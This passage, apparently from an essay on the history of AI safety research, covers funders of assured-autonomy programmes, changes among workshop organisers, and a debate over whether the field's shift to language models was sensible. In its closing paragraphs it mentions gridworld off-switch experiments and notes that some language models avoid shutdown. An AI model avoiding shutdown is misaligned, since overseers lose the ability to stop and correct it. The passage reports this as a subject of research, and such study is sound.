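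Engineers depended on funders who wanted to certify machines. The charity Lloyd's Register Foundation funded York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme from 2018, and in 2024 supported the university centre that succeeded it. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran an Assured Autonomy programme from about the same time. In France, the state and companies such as Thales and Valeo supported Confiance.ai from 2021 to 2024. Confiance.ai had a panel at SafeAI 2023 and a keynote at AISafety 2024. SafeAI 2023 also included a talk from Siemens on safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains. Many of these programmes had fixed end dates, so research groups had to find new sponsors every few years. York did, which helps explain why its work on safety cases continued.

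The joint workshops relied on volunteers with other jobs. CSER sponsored AISafety in 2019, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, its link to the organisers, was no longer an editor after 2021, according to dblp's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*. By 2023, Espinoza had left his research institute for a European body that funds electronics research, and Gabriel Pedroza, who took over as lead organiser, soon moved to the software company Ansys. Neither is known to have given his new job as a reason for stopping, but a series that depends on a few people can end when they become busy, even if many authors still want to submit.

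### Was the concentration on language models sensible?

Turner summed up the case for this shift in 2024 by remarking that the old examples now looked quaint. Researchers had used gridworlds as stand-ins for capable systems that nobody had yet built. Once such systems existed, it made sense to test them directly, because a flaw in them can affect real users. The Singapore Consensus reflects a similar judgement in concentrating on general-purpose systems and leaving out self-driving cars.

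Engineers and roboticists object that physical machines still need safety research. The organisers of the IJCAI Workshop on Safe Physical AI, first planned for August 2026, argue that robots are now capable enough to work among people, which makes their safety an urgent research priority. SAIAD's organisers say that impressive demonstrations are not statistical evidence of safety, and that changing surroundings still expose serious weaknesses.

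Other critics are more concerned with who decides what the field studies. In PhilEvents' *CFP* for an October 2026 workshop in Copenhagen, the organisers complain that people are spending millions on "speculative research" into existential risk and that safety centres are investing heavily in lobbying. This criticism is about the money behind such research and would apply just as well if the money had gone to gridworlds. The 16% figure also counts against the idea that a few funders control what appears at the main conferences. The paper that reports the figure raises a milder concern, calling for future support to make safety research more diverse and useful, not only to increase the number of papers.

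The case for concentration is stronger when researchers want to know what current systems do than when they want to know why. In a gridworld, the experimenter knows the reward and can change one thing at a time, as Riedl and Harrison did when they moved the off switch by one cell. Researchers still disagree, for example, about why some language models avoid shutdown, and small agents that cost very little to train could help test the competing explanations.

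Most of the growth in papers on language models came from people who were new to safety, so it doesn't by itself show that other work declined. WAISE and York's research on safety cases continued throughout. The shift did more harm to methods that only a few alignment researchers had been developing. When Krakovna and Turner moved to other subjects, the newcomers, who had mostly started with language models, had little reason to take up side-effect penalties designed for gridworlds.
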